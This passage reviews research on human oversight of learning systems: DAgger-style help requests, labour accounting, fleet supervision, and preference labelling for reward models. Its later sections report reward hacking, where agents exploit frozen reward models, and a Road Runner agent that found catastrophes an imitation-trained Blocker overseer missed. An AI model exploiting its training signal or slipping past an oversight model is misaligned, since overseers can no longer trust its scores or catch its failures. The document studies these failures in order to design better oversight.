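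Each method in the table had 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. For HG-DAgger, that includes steps on which the expert only watched.

| Method | Who decides | Expert labels | Total steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Machine | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Machine | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Machine | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

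The expert succeeded 84% of the time. For the same amount of attention, the older machine gates did no better than a watching person, and they needed more than twice as many labels and more driving. Only AIM's rule made automatic requests worthwhile here.

That result needs testing with people, because the experts were neural networks. In the opening human-gated runs, the simulated expert stepped in whenever the gap was too large, which is nearly the same rule AIM assumes. Real people may step in early because they are nervous or late because they are distracted, and their decisions would be harder to predict. The measure of attention also leaves out the time a person needs to switch tasks.

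*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) changes both the threshold for asking the teacher and what happens after the robot asks. The robot shows the teacher its plan, such as which bolt it will pick up and where it will put it. The teacher confirms a correct plan, which becomes a training example, or demonstrates the right action if the plan is wrong. A wrong plan may still fit a different instruction. If the robot was told to insert the yellow bolt but planned to insert the red one, the teacher can save the plan under "insert the red bolt".

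These answers show how often the learner fails at each level of uncertainty. The user can therefore set a target for sensitivity, the share of the learner's failures that the teacher gets to check in advance. The robot makes a request when its uncertainty reaches a threshold γ, and otherwise at random with probability p. If the threshold alone catches a share σ_γ of failures, the total is

σ = σ_γ + p(1 − σ_γ)

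To catch 90% of failures (σ = 0.9), the uncertainty threshold has to catch 87.5% of them, since the random requests catch a fifth of the rest (p = 0.2). Nobody checks the remaining actions, so software estimates how many of them failed from the relation between uncertainty and failure in the checked ones.

In four simulated pick-and-place tasks, ASkDAgger matched or outperformed SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with far fewer demonstrations of the right action. It kept sensitivity close to the 90% target. But the teacher still has to look at every plan the robot shows, so the time saved depends on how easy the plans are to check. The approach suits occasional decisions, such as where to place a bolt, but would be impractical for steering ten times a second.

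### Asking for a particular demonstration

A gate picks the moment for a request, but the person then has to start from whatever state the learner has reached. With a small budget, several requests may also go to the same weakness. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, let the learner fail first and then choose what to ask for:

1. Run the policy from many starting positions and keep the failed episodes.
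2. In each one, mark where the policy first became unreliable, using a signal from an earlier gate called Diff-DAgger.
3. Group the failures by the object's position and angle, its distance from the gripper and how far the episode had got.
4. Choose one of the largest groups, favouring serious failures and avoiding groups like those already corrected.
5. Have a language model propose where the next demonstration should start. Software rejects any start that the robot can't reach or that the policy can already handle.
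6. Collect the demonstration and retrain.

Every method compared was retrained after each demonstration. The table shows success rates in per cent after 20 demonstrations for four of the ten settings.

| Task and input | SafeDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | DISEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, images | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.7 | – | 91.3 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, exact positions | 82.0 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 94.1 | 96.1 |
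| Wiping a surface, images | 69.6 | 84.4 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Opening a door, images | 82.4 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 88.6 |

DISEIL had the highest average in all ten settings, tying in one, but its lead over the next-best method averaged only 2.8 points. In the three settings where Khanal and colleagues varied the budget, the lead was 9.1 points with ten demonstrations and 2.9 with 20, so choosing what to ask for is most useful when expert time is very limited. The older gates performed almost equally well on the grid and door tasks, so the choice between them hardly matters on some tasks.

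Most of the benefit seems to come from the grouping. When the system picked the single worst failure instead, success fell by 4.4 points. All the tests were in simulation, and only the grid world tests used demonstrations from a person. The budget counted demonstrations rather than time, and a demonstration that starts before the mistake may take longer to give than a rescue.

### When the learner is wrong and doesn't ask

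A machine gate works only if the learner's signals rise when the learner is about to make a mistake. In the cloth-folding trials, both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the robot did not request help, even though its action was far from what the person would have done. Three of SafeDAgger's eight failures had the same cause. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that a gate based on variance alone allows arbitrarily large errors in states the learner knows well.

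In a driving example from Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human expert thought a takeover was necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold for requesting help. Later in training, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the learner could already handle.

Confident mistakes can also survive retraining. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same expert, so they can all make the same mistake and still agree. Their agreement triggers no request, so the dataset gets no correction and the next policy may repeat the mistake. Labelling every step would have corrected it in the following round. A falling query rate can therefore mean either that the learner has improved or that its remaining mistakes no longer trigger requests.

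One reply is to use a better signal. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate can flag a familiar state where the task often fails, and AIM's score stays high while the learner still differs from the expert in states the expert has labelled. Both signals are still predictions learned from limited data, and Hoque and colleagues advise trusting the risk estimate only near states in its training data.

Random requests don't depend on any signal. At ASkDAgger's rate of 20%, the teacher first sees a mistake that the learner always makes with confidence on its fifth occurrence, on average. Training then concentrates on that mistake. Before a final adjustment, a recent failure made with full confidence gets a priority of 2, a recent success made with full confidence gets 0, and both priorities move towards 1 as the examples age. This works well for common mistakes, but a mistake that comes up once in 1,000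 decisions would take about 5,000 decisions to find, with an average of four occurrences going unchecked first.

DISEIL identifies failures by their outcome, so it also catches those where the learner was confident. If the unreliability signal never rises for long, the software marks the step where it was highest. This is the most direct way to handle confident failures, but it needs a dependable test of success and a setting where failure does little harm. A simulator provides both, while a car on a public road provides neither because it would have to crash for the failure to be detected.

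A person watching the learner can catch the first occurrence, because their judgement doesn't come from the learner's training data. But this takes their full attention, and they can still miss things. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. For sorting parts, where a wrong pick wastes a few seconds, it makes sense to let the machine ask for help and to add random checks. When a single mistake can't be undone, the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on the learner's own requests, so someone still has to watch and most of the saving in attention is lost.

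## How much human work does oversight take, and how good is it?

Many comparisons of training methods count labels but not the time people spend watching the learner. They also treat all labels as equally good, although people give much worse labels in some roles than in others.

### Counting hours instead of labels

One way to count all the work is

labour = W + O + S × c + K × t

W is the time a person spends watching without acting. O is the time they spend operating the machine, including resets. S is the number of times control switches between the person and the machine, and c is how long each switch takes. K is the number of labels the person gives without controlling the machine, and t is the time per label. The burden formula in LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, includes only O and S × c.

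In an invented example, a robot sorts parts for ten hours at ten steps a second, and every step under human control counts as a label. On the first schedule, a person watches the whole run and takes over 40 times, for 15 seconds each. Because they are already following the task, each change of control takes them one second.

On the second schedule, the person does other work and the robot requests help 80 times. The person again helps for 15 seconds each time, and each change of control now takes 15 seconds. Afterwards, the person labels 200 recorded moments, at three seconds each, to catch mistakes that didn't trigger a request.

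| | Constant watching | On call |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 6,000 | 12,200 |
| Watching (W) | 590 minutes | 0 |
| Operating (O) | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Switching (S × c) | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| Labelling recordings (K × t) | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Total | About 10 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |

Being on call takes twice as many labels but less than an eighth as many hours. The saving in hours depends on the robot not asking for help too often. Each request takes 45 seconds of the person's time, so 80 requests an hour would leave no time for other work.

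Real experiments show the same problem with counting labels. When Spencer and colleagues trained a model car, HG-DAgger needed 28% fewer expert steps than their own method and half as much driving in total (560 steps compared with 1,120). A person had to watch all the driving, so counting only expert steps understates how much time HG-DAgger saved.

In the mug-hanging test by Ai and colleagues, between 40% and 55% of each operator's episodes needed no takeover. Someone still watched each of those episodes, although they add nothing to the number of human actions.

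This work is also hard to plan. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that nobody knows in advance how many corrections a policy will need before it is good enough.

### Why labels get worse without control

A person can label the learner's states without taking control, as in the original DAgger. Suppose a car drifts to the left and the person turns a disconnected steering wheel slightly to the right. The learner is still driving, so the car keeps drifting. This feels to the person like a lag in the steering, and they turn the wheel further. The dataset then contains a sharp right turn where the car needed a gentle one. With a working wheel, the person would have felt the car respond and eased off.

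One reason Spencer and colleagues give for preferring interventions is that experts who don't control the car or experience the consequences of their advice respond late and then overcorrect.

People also make different kinds of mistakes when they correct a learner. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, asked 34 people to correct 12 recorded drives in a simulator, using a steering wheel. A planning program calculated the right steering at each moment. A neural network then learned each person's habits, such as reacting late or turning too far, and adjusted their corrections to compensate. This improved the corrections by 63%, measured against the planner's steering.

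So much of the error was predictable that it can't have been mostly random. Random errors tend to average out as the dataset grows, but a habit of turning too far does not. The correction needs practice drives with known right answers, and it assumes that people keep the same habits from one task to another.

### Comparing demonstrations with advice

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether this problem can cancel out the benefit of training on the learner's own states. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then collected data in two ways, in an order that varied between students:

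- Human-centred: the student gave 40 more demonstrations.
- Robot-centred: the robot made 40 attempts with its current policy. The student watched each one afterwards at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done. The robot retrained after the first 20 attempts.

The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on advice about 40%. The advice covered every step of the robot's attempts, so a low query rate does not explain the lower success rate. The advice also did not save much time, since watching an attempt at half speed takes twice as long as the attempt.

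To check the quality of the advice, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students perform the task with the controller and then try to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students knew how to do the task, but their advice left much of that knowledge out of the dataset.

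The robot's attempts also led to harder situations. Some required the arm to back up or change direction quickly, which the demonstrations rarely did. The policies trained on advice had larger errors on data they hadn't seen. The experiment can't separate the effect of harder situations from that of poor labels, and a better way of giving advice might have narrowed the gap.

Simulations help to explain the result. On 100 random grid worlds with a perfect teacher, the robot-centred method did better when the learner was a simple linear model. With a much more flexible model, the two methods improved at the same rate. They still did when 30% of the teacher's labels were random, although both then needed more data. A flexible learner therefore gained little from the robot-centred method even with good labels, so the method had little advantage to offset the harm from bad labels.

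Laskey and colleagues also prove that the robot-centred method can fail permanently. Their example has three forks in a row and a learner that can only choose "always left" or "always right". The best route is left at every fork, but once the learner has gone right at the first fork, the best choice at the other two is right. A learner that starts with "always right" therefore gets the labels left, right, right on every run. Because two of the three labels are "right", the learner never changes.

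More initial demonstrations make such a bad start unlikely, and a learner that could choose separately at each fork would escape it. The example doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because the guarantee only compares the learner with the best available policy on the states the learner visited.

Training on the learner's own states may still be worthwhile, but this evidence shows that the benefit can disappear if people have to label those states from a recording. With interventions, people still correct the learner in states it reaches, but they can act normally and feel the machine respond. Spencer and colleagues argue that intervening is also easier than supplying isolated actions on demand, because people are sensitive to timing when they share control.

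Simulations by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues suggest that when an expert takes over affects how much the learner gains from the expert's effort. An expert who took over at the first small error spent more steps in control and kept the learner from reaching the states it needed to learn about. An expert who waited too long gave it almost no instruction. The best threshold for taking over was in between, but the simulated experts had an exact threshold, which a person doesn't have. In *Learning from Interventions*, an earlier version of the work, the researchers acknowledge that supervision still requires alertness and that they had not yet run a user study to measure the burden.

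### How demanding the work feels

An hour of watching and an hour of operating may not be equally tiring. Researchers often measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) explains that people normally fill it in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights the six ratings, while the "raw" version takes a plain average.

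*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the raw version to test a way of having software do most of the operating. A person demonstrates the task once and marks which parts of the movement need precision. From then on, the software, called an "assistant expert", finds the object in the camera image, works out how its position differs from the demonstration and adapts the recorded movement to fit.

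The assistant provides the rest of the ten starting demonstrations. In four later rounds of five runs each, control passes at random between the assistant and the learner. The assistant's chance of acting falls from 70% in the first round to 24% in the fourth, but the assistant always acts when the arm is close to the object. The learner retrains after each round. The person watches throughout and takes over only when the task is about to fail.

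Ten people tried this on two simulated tasks, and five of them also tried it on two tasks with a physical robot arm. The table gives their average workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The comparison is with whichever of HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius had the lowest total workload.

| Task | Participants | Best existing method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball in a hoop (simulated) | 10 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
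| Chicken in a saucepan (simulated) | 10 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hanging up a cup (physical) | 5 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck in a cooker (physical) | 5 | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The share of actions that came from a person fell by a factor of nine to ten, and average success stayed within four percentage points of the other methods. Rated workload fell by just over half. It may have fallen less than the share of actions because people still had to watch every run. The ratings are also subjective, so a score of 60 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much work as a score of 30.

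Zhang and colleagues report that the reduction is statistically significant (p < 0.01). With only five people, their test could not reach that level on one task unless each person gave several ratings, so the evidence is stronger for the simulated tasks.

The method also needs a software assistant that can already do most of the task. On the simulated tasks, the assistant alone succeeded 92% and 89% of the time. The learner was still slightly worse than the assistant after 30 demonstrations and corrected runs, but after 80 it succeeded 98% and 94% of the time. If no software assistant can handle a task, a person would have to take over the operating again.

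*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) also found a smaller workload when a machine did more of the operating. Its 24 participants steered a group of robots either directly or by giving commands to a helper robot that herded the group. The helper lowered average workload from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. The study involved no learning, and participants still had to follow the shape of the group and decide when to change commands.

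### One person, many robots

A person can't watch a hundred robots at once, so a large fleet needs some way to decide which robots get help. A small user study of ThriftyDAgger suggests that such a method can leave the supervisor time for other work. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next-best method, ThriftyDAgger improved people's performance on the concentration task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration.

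Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the problem to many robots and several people. All the robots use the same policy, so each learns from help given to any of the others. At every step, the software assigns people as follows:

1. Give each robot a priority score.
2. Keep each person with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if that robot still has high priority.
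3. Send anyone who is free to the highest-priority robot that has no helper.
4. Leave robots with a score of zero alone, even if someone is free.

The preferred score, C.U.R., gives first priority to robots that are stuck and need a reset, then to those in states where the policy is uncertain, and then to those likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, though, stuck robots have to wait, because the policy is still so poor that a reset robot would soon get stuck again, and the person's time is better spent teaching.

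To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort:

(people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The reward is the number of completed tasks, and human time is the time people spend helping or resetting robots, in hundreds of steps. The 1 avoids division by zero when nobody helps. The measure is roughly the reward per robot divided by the human time per person. Because it rises when more people share the same total work, it doesn't measure how many tasks a fleet completes per hour of labour.

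In simulations with 100 robots and ten helpers, C.U.R.'s return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. Hoque and colleagues then ran each finished policy without further teaching. The table shows how many tasks the fleet completed in 10,000 steps.

| Training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Handling a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
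| Help for random robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Help for uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The expert itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The extra demonstrations took as much human time, on average, as C.U.R., and the random method aimed for the same amount. Helping the learner in states it reached itself worked far better than spending the same time on more demonstrations. Choosing which robots to help mattered much less. Random help did almost as well as C.U.R. on two-legged walking and better on the cube task. C.U.R.'s advantage was clearer during training, when it completed more tasks than the other methods.

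On the two walking tasks, the robot fleet gave the highest return on human effort with ten helpers. It completed more tasks with 25, but going from 25 to 50 added almost nothing. A single helper spent all their time on resets, because robots got stuck faster than one person could free them.

A minimum takeover length of five steps worked best. With a minimum of one step, robots got control back too early, and with 20 or more, people kept helping after the problem was over.

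These results leave out two terms of the labour formula, watching and switching, because the "people" were trained networks that always knew what every robot was doing and moved between robots instantly. If taking control and handing it back each took 15 steps, a five-step takeover would use 35 steps of a person's time, seven times the measured amount. Longer, less frequent takeovers might then be better.

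The same study included one test with real people, in which two people helped four robot arms push blocks. C.U.R. did best there too, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good moves, which makes the policy appear uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

### Blocking every dangerous action

The most demanding kind of oversight is to check every action before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning Atari games by trial and error. Two of the researchers watched slowed-down games and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The query rate was 100% of steps, and the feedback delay was less than zero because the judgement came before the action took effect.

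Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the team invented some. In the table-tennis game Pong, the paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen. To estimate the human time needed, Saunders and colleagues use

time = t × ρ × n

where t is the time a person takes to check one observation, n is the number of catastrophic examples needed, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. This is the K × t term of the labour formula, with K = ρ × n. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and n was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

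This estimate depends mainly on ρ, which rose to about 100,000 as the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. So the safer the learner, the longer a person has to watch to collect each example. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this kind of oversight would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges.

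A second network, the Blocker, was trained to imitate the person's decisions so that the human work wouldn't grow with the length of training. The person watched for about four and a half hours, then the Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or in Space Invaders, where agents were not allowed to shoot their own barriers. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone, so one period of watching could serve several training runs.

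The Blocker had to stay on permanently. Agents that received penalties but were no longer blocked kept causing occasional catastrophes, because they gradually forgot what they had learned about catastrophic actions. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Imitating the overseer worked less well in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Agents can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying that level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a way to die in the top corner of the screen that an early version of the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Deaths then became almost as frequent as they were without oversight.

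The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels and trained it again. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. However, a person could prevent all the catastrophes in these tests at the last moment, and many real accidents begin much earlier.

The Road Runner failure was another case of distribution shift, this time in the overseer, because the Blocker learned from an early agent's behaviour and then had to judge a later agent's. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent changes. They also suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, which would lower ρ, and letting the person take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations. Any rule for when to take those breaks would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe.

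*UniIntervene++* (2026) extends the idea with an intervention agent for physical robots that keeps learning alongside the policy. The agent decides when to step in, chooses the correction and hands back control, but a person can still take over if it fails.

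## Must preference labels be gathered while the model is training?

Like the Blocker in Road Runner, a reward model can go out of date because it learned from people's comparisons of older behaviour.

A developer can keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, or collect them first and limit how far the policy moves from the behaviour people judged. The choice mainly affects how often the reward model is retrained, since either approach can ask people for labels equally rarely. In 2017, evidence from games favoured collecting labels throughout training. Researchers working on language models then moved to large batches, and by 2022 Anthropic was updating its models about once a week.

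### Why a reward model misjudges new behaviour

The formula that reward models use to predict people's choices is called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It can be rewritten as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two predicted rewards, R(A) and R(B). If the difference is 2, people are predicted to choose the clip with the higher reward 88% of the time, whether the rewards are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. Fitting the network to people's choices therefore sets the reward differences between clips like the ones they compared, and the network can only extrapolate to behaviour that nobody has compared.

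Suppose people compare clips of an untrained policy playing Pong. The policy misses most balls and almost never wins a point. The reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but the clips contain little evidence that winning a point is better than just returning the ball.

The policy makes the problem worse because it is trained towards behaviour with a high predicted reward, and the highest predictions are often mistakes. For example, a reward model might score 1,000 strategies, each worth between 0 and 10. If it is exactly right about 999 of them but predicts 15 for one that is worth nothing, its average error is only 0.015, yet a policy that maximises predicted reward will choose the worthless strategy. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in ways its designers did not want.

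### Fresh labels in games

Christiano and colleagues kept sending people pairs of recent clips to compare while the policy and the reward model trained in parallel. To choose the pairs, software drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the predictions of three reward models differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

People made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Each Atari comparison showed two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps the policy practised for. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing, so asking for fewer labels would have saved little.

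With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

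People labelled less often as training went on, answering about half as many questions per step each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the policy a usable reward model early on while still providing some labels for its later behaviour. In the Atari games, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run it no longer used the oldest 2,500. Those labels were still correct, but they would have outweighed the few labels on the policy's current behaviour.

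Such a schedule is harder to keep with people than with software. Contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels could cluster around a narrow range of situations. In most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number generated from the game's score, or slightly worse. They often did only as well as 3,300 generated labels.

To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with labels gathered only at the start of training. In Pong, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They kept up extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

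Software generated the labels in this test from the game's true score, so careless labelling can't explain the rallies. The labels were accurate, but they covered only clips from before the policy had learned to play. The test is harsh on fixed labels, since an untrained Atari policy does little that resembles good play. It doesn't show how well a second batch of labels halfway through training would have worked.

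Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, started from a better position. Their agents first learned from an expert's demonstrations of nine games and then from comparisons. The largest label budget was 6,800, about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 an hour. After an initial batch of 500, the labelling rate was roughly proportional to

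5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of steps the agent has practised. The rate halves by 5 million steps and is down to one eleventh at 50 million, when training ends.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth of this budget. With about 1,100 labels, the agents beat pure imitation in most of the games. More labels helped most in games that were hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, if the agent also had demonstrations. In BeamRider without demonstrations, performance peaked with a small budget and fell with larger ones. All four budgets followed the same schedule, so comparing them shows the effect of the query rate but not when to ask for labels.

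The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time and then trained on everything labelled so far. When people supplied the labels, they did so about every six hours, after roughly 1.2 million steps. So people could give even "online" feedback long after the behaviour they were judging.

In a separate experiment on the timing of labels, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model kept learning alongside it, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed, because the new agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

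The frozen models were trained on labels from an entire training run, including the skilled play at the end. So training on skilled play doesn't make a reward model safe to freeze. A new agent explores differently and can find mistakes in the reward model that the first agent never ran into. When labelling continues, a trick that the agent uses often starts to appear in the clips people label, and they can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance with continued labelling, but persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback.

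Fresh labels don't help if people reward the wrong thing, because more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce the mistake. In Pong and Breakout, the human labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes got the most reward from the resulting reward model by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

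### Fresh labels for text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In two tasks, the model continued a story in a happy style or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. The researchers had labellers choose the best of four responses, rather than the better of two, to get more information each time someone read a text.

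For the version with fresh labels, Ziegler and colleagues set the number of labels they wanted before practice response n:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/M)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts training, N is the final number of labels, and M is the total number of practice responses, two million here. Halfway through training, n/M is ½, so the last bracket is 1 − ¼ = ¾, which means people have supplied three quarters of the labels gathered during training. If N₀ were 10,000 and N were 60,000, they would have supplied 10,000 + ¾ × 50,000 = 47,500 labels by then.

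The reward model was trained once at the start and 19 more times, each after the same number of new labels. The number of responses between retrainings grew a great deal, with the first twentieth of the later labels arriving within about 51,000 responses and the last twentieth taking about 447,000. If the labellers fell behind schedule, the policy's training paused until they caught up.

Ziegler and colleagues compared gathering labels during training with using a fixed set of labels, which people gave only to the original model's responses. The table shows which model's responses labellers preferred.

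| Task | Labels for each policy | Fresh labels preferred | Fixed labels preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy style | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no real difference to style, because the model could learn it from very few examples. They seemed to help with summaries, and the paper's introduction gives an even higher figure for Reddit posts, 71%. But training runs varied a lot, and repeating them with people was expensive. On Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels lost to one trained with 30,000 by 60% to 40%. The extra labels are unlikely to have done harm, so chance alone can probably produce gaps nearly as large as the one between fresh and fixed labels.

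It is also unclear what the labellers were rewarding. The best summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and for Reddit posts, labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time. Copying makes a summary easy to check for accuracy, and some labellers may have looked for little else. Researchers who judged the same sets of four responses agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers less than half the time.

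Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed the continuous labelling for this. The contractor, Scale AI, had to return labels quickly, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. The system was also hard to build and debug because labelling, reward-model training and policy training depended on one another, so a fault in one stopped all three.

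A programming error reversed the reward without stopping the run, and the policy still stayed close to natural-sounding text. Because the labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished, which shows that people can keep supplying labels without anyone watching the training as a whole. The researchers suggest that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

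### From continuous labels to batches

To avoid these problems, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting one batch of labels, training the reward model on it, and keeping that model fixed while the policy trained. The next batch of labels would then cover the new policy's responses. This makes feedback slower but leaves time to check the labels.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put the plan into practice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far. They also gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and told them how well they were doing. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because labellers chose between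 two options instead of four and would agree 50% of the time by chance.

The summaries were also much better. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated such summaries. This shows that good results don't require labels to arrive continuously. It doesn't show that batches train a better policy than continuous labels, because the models were also larger and the labels more reliable.

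The comparisons were collected in more than one batch and included responses from the current policy, the original policy and several other sources. The data was therefore updated in large steps as the policy changed. The dataset contained about 65,000 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic shortened the steps to roughly a week. Over about five weeks, they released new versions of a chatbot to their paid labellers, each time adding the new comparisons to the old ones and training new reward models and policies. They kept several versions in use at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied and therefore less informative to compare.

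They updated because the reward model became less reliable as responses improved. Its training data contained few very good responses, and the differences between them were subtle. In one test, they split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other to score its responses independently. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors in the model it was trained against.

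Even the final reward model, trained on all the data, was less accurate on newer responses. It agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between responses from the original chatbot, but on only 67% of those between responses from the weekly versions.

The updated chatbot was clearly better, but it had also trained on about 20% more data and with improved settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with two policies:

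- One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original chatbot.
- The other used the same total, split evenly between the original chatbot, the weekly versions, and responses chosen by an early reward model, usually as the best of 16.

All other settings were the same, and people clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the original ones. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly versions, so the test can't show how much they contributed. It also didn't compare weekly versions with daily or monthly ones. The labellers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more accurate.

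### Did a penalty keep the language models safe?

Fixed labels caused endless rallies in Pong, yet they taught GPT-2 a writing style as well as fresh ones did. A comment on the blog post *on learning to summarize* suggests that a penalty explains the difference. The Pong policies were free to move as far as they liked from the behaviour in the labelled clips. Ziegler and Stiennon and their colleagues instead trained the policy π to maximise

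r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where r(y) is the predicted reward of response y, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β = 0.1, that response loses 0.46 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved.

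The explanation makes sense because the reward model should be most accurate near the responses people have compared. Stiennon and colleagues tested it by training policies against an earlier reward model with penalties of different strengths. With a strong penalty, people liked the summaries better than before this training. As the penalty weakened, predicted reward kept rising but people's ratings began to fall. Eventually, people liked summaries less when their predicted rewards were higher.

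So a penalty can prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't account for all the results:

| Experiment | Penalty | Result with fixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pong (Christiano and colleagues) | None | Some policies never learned to score |
| Style (Ziegler and colleagues) | Yes | As good as fresh labels |
| Summaries (Ziegler and colleagues) | Yes | Apparently worse than fresh labels |
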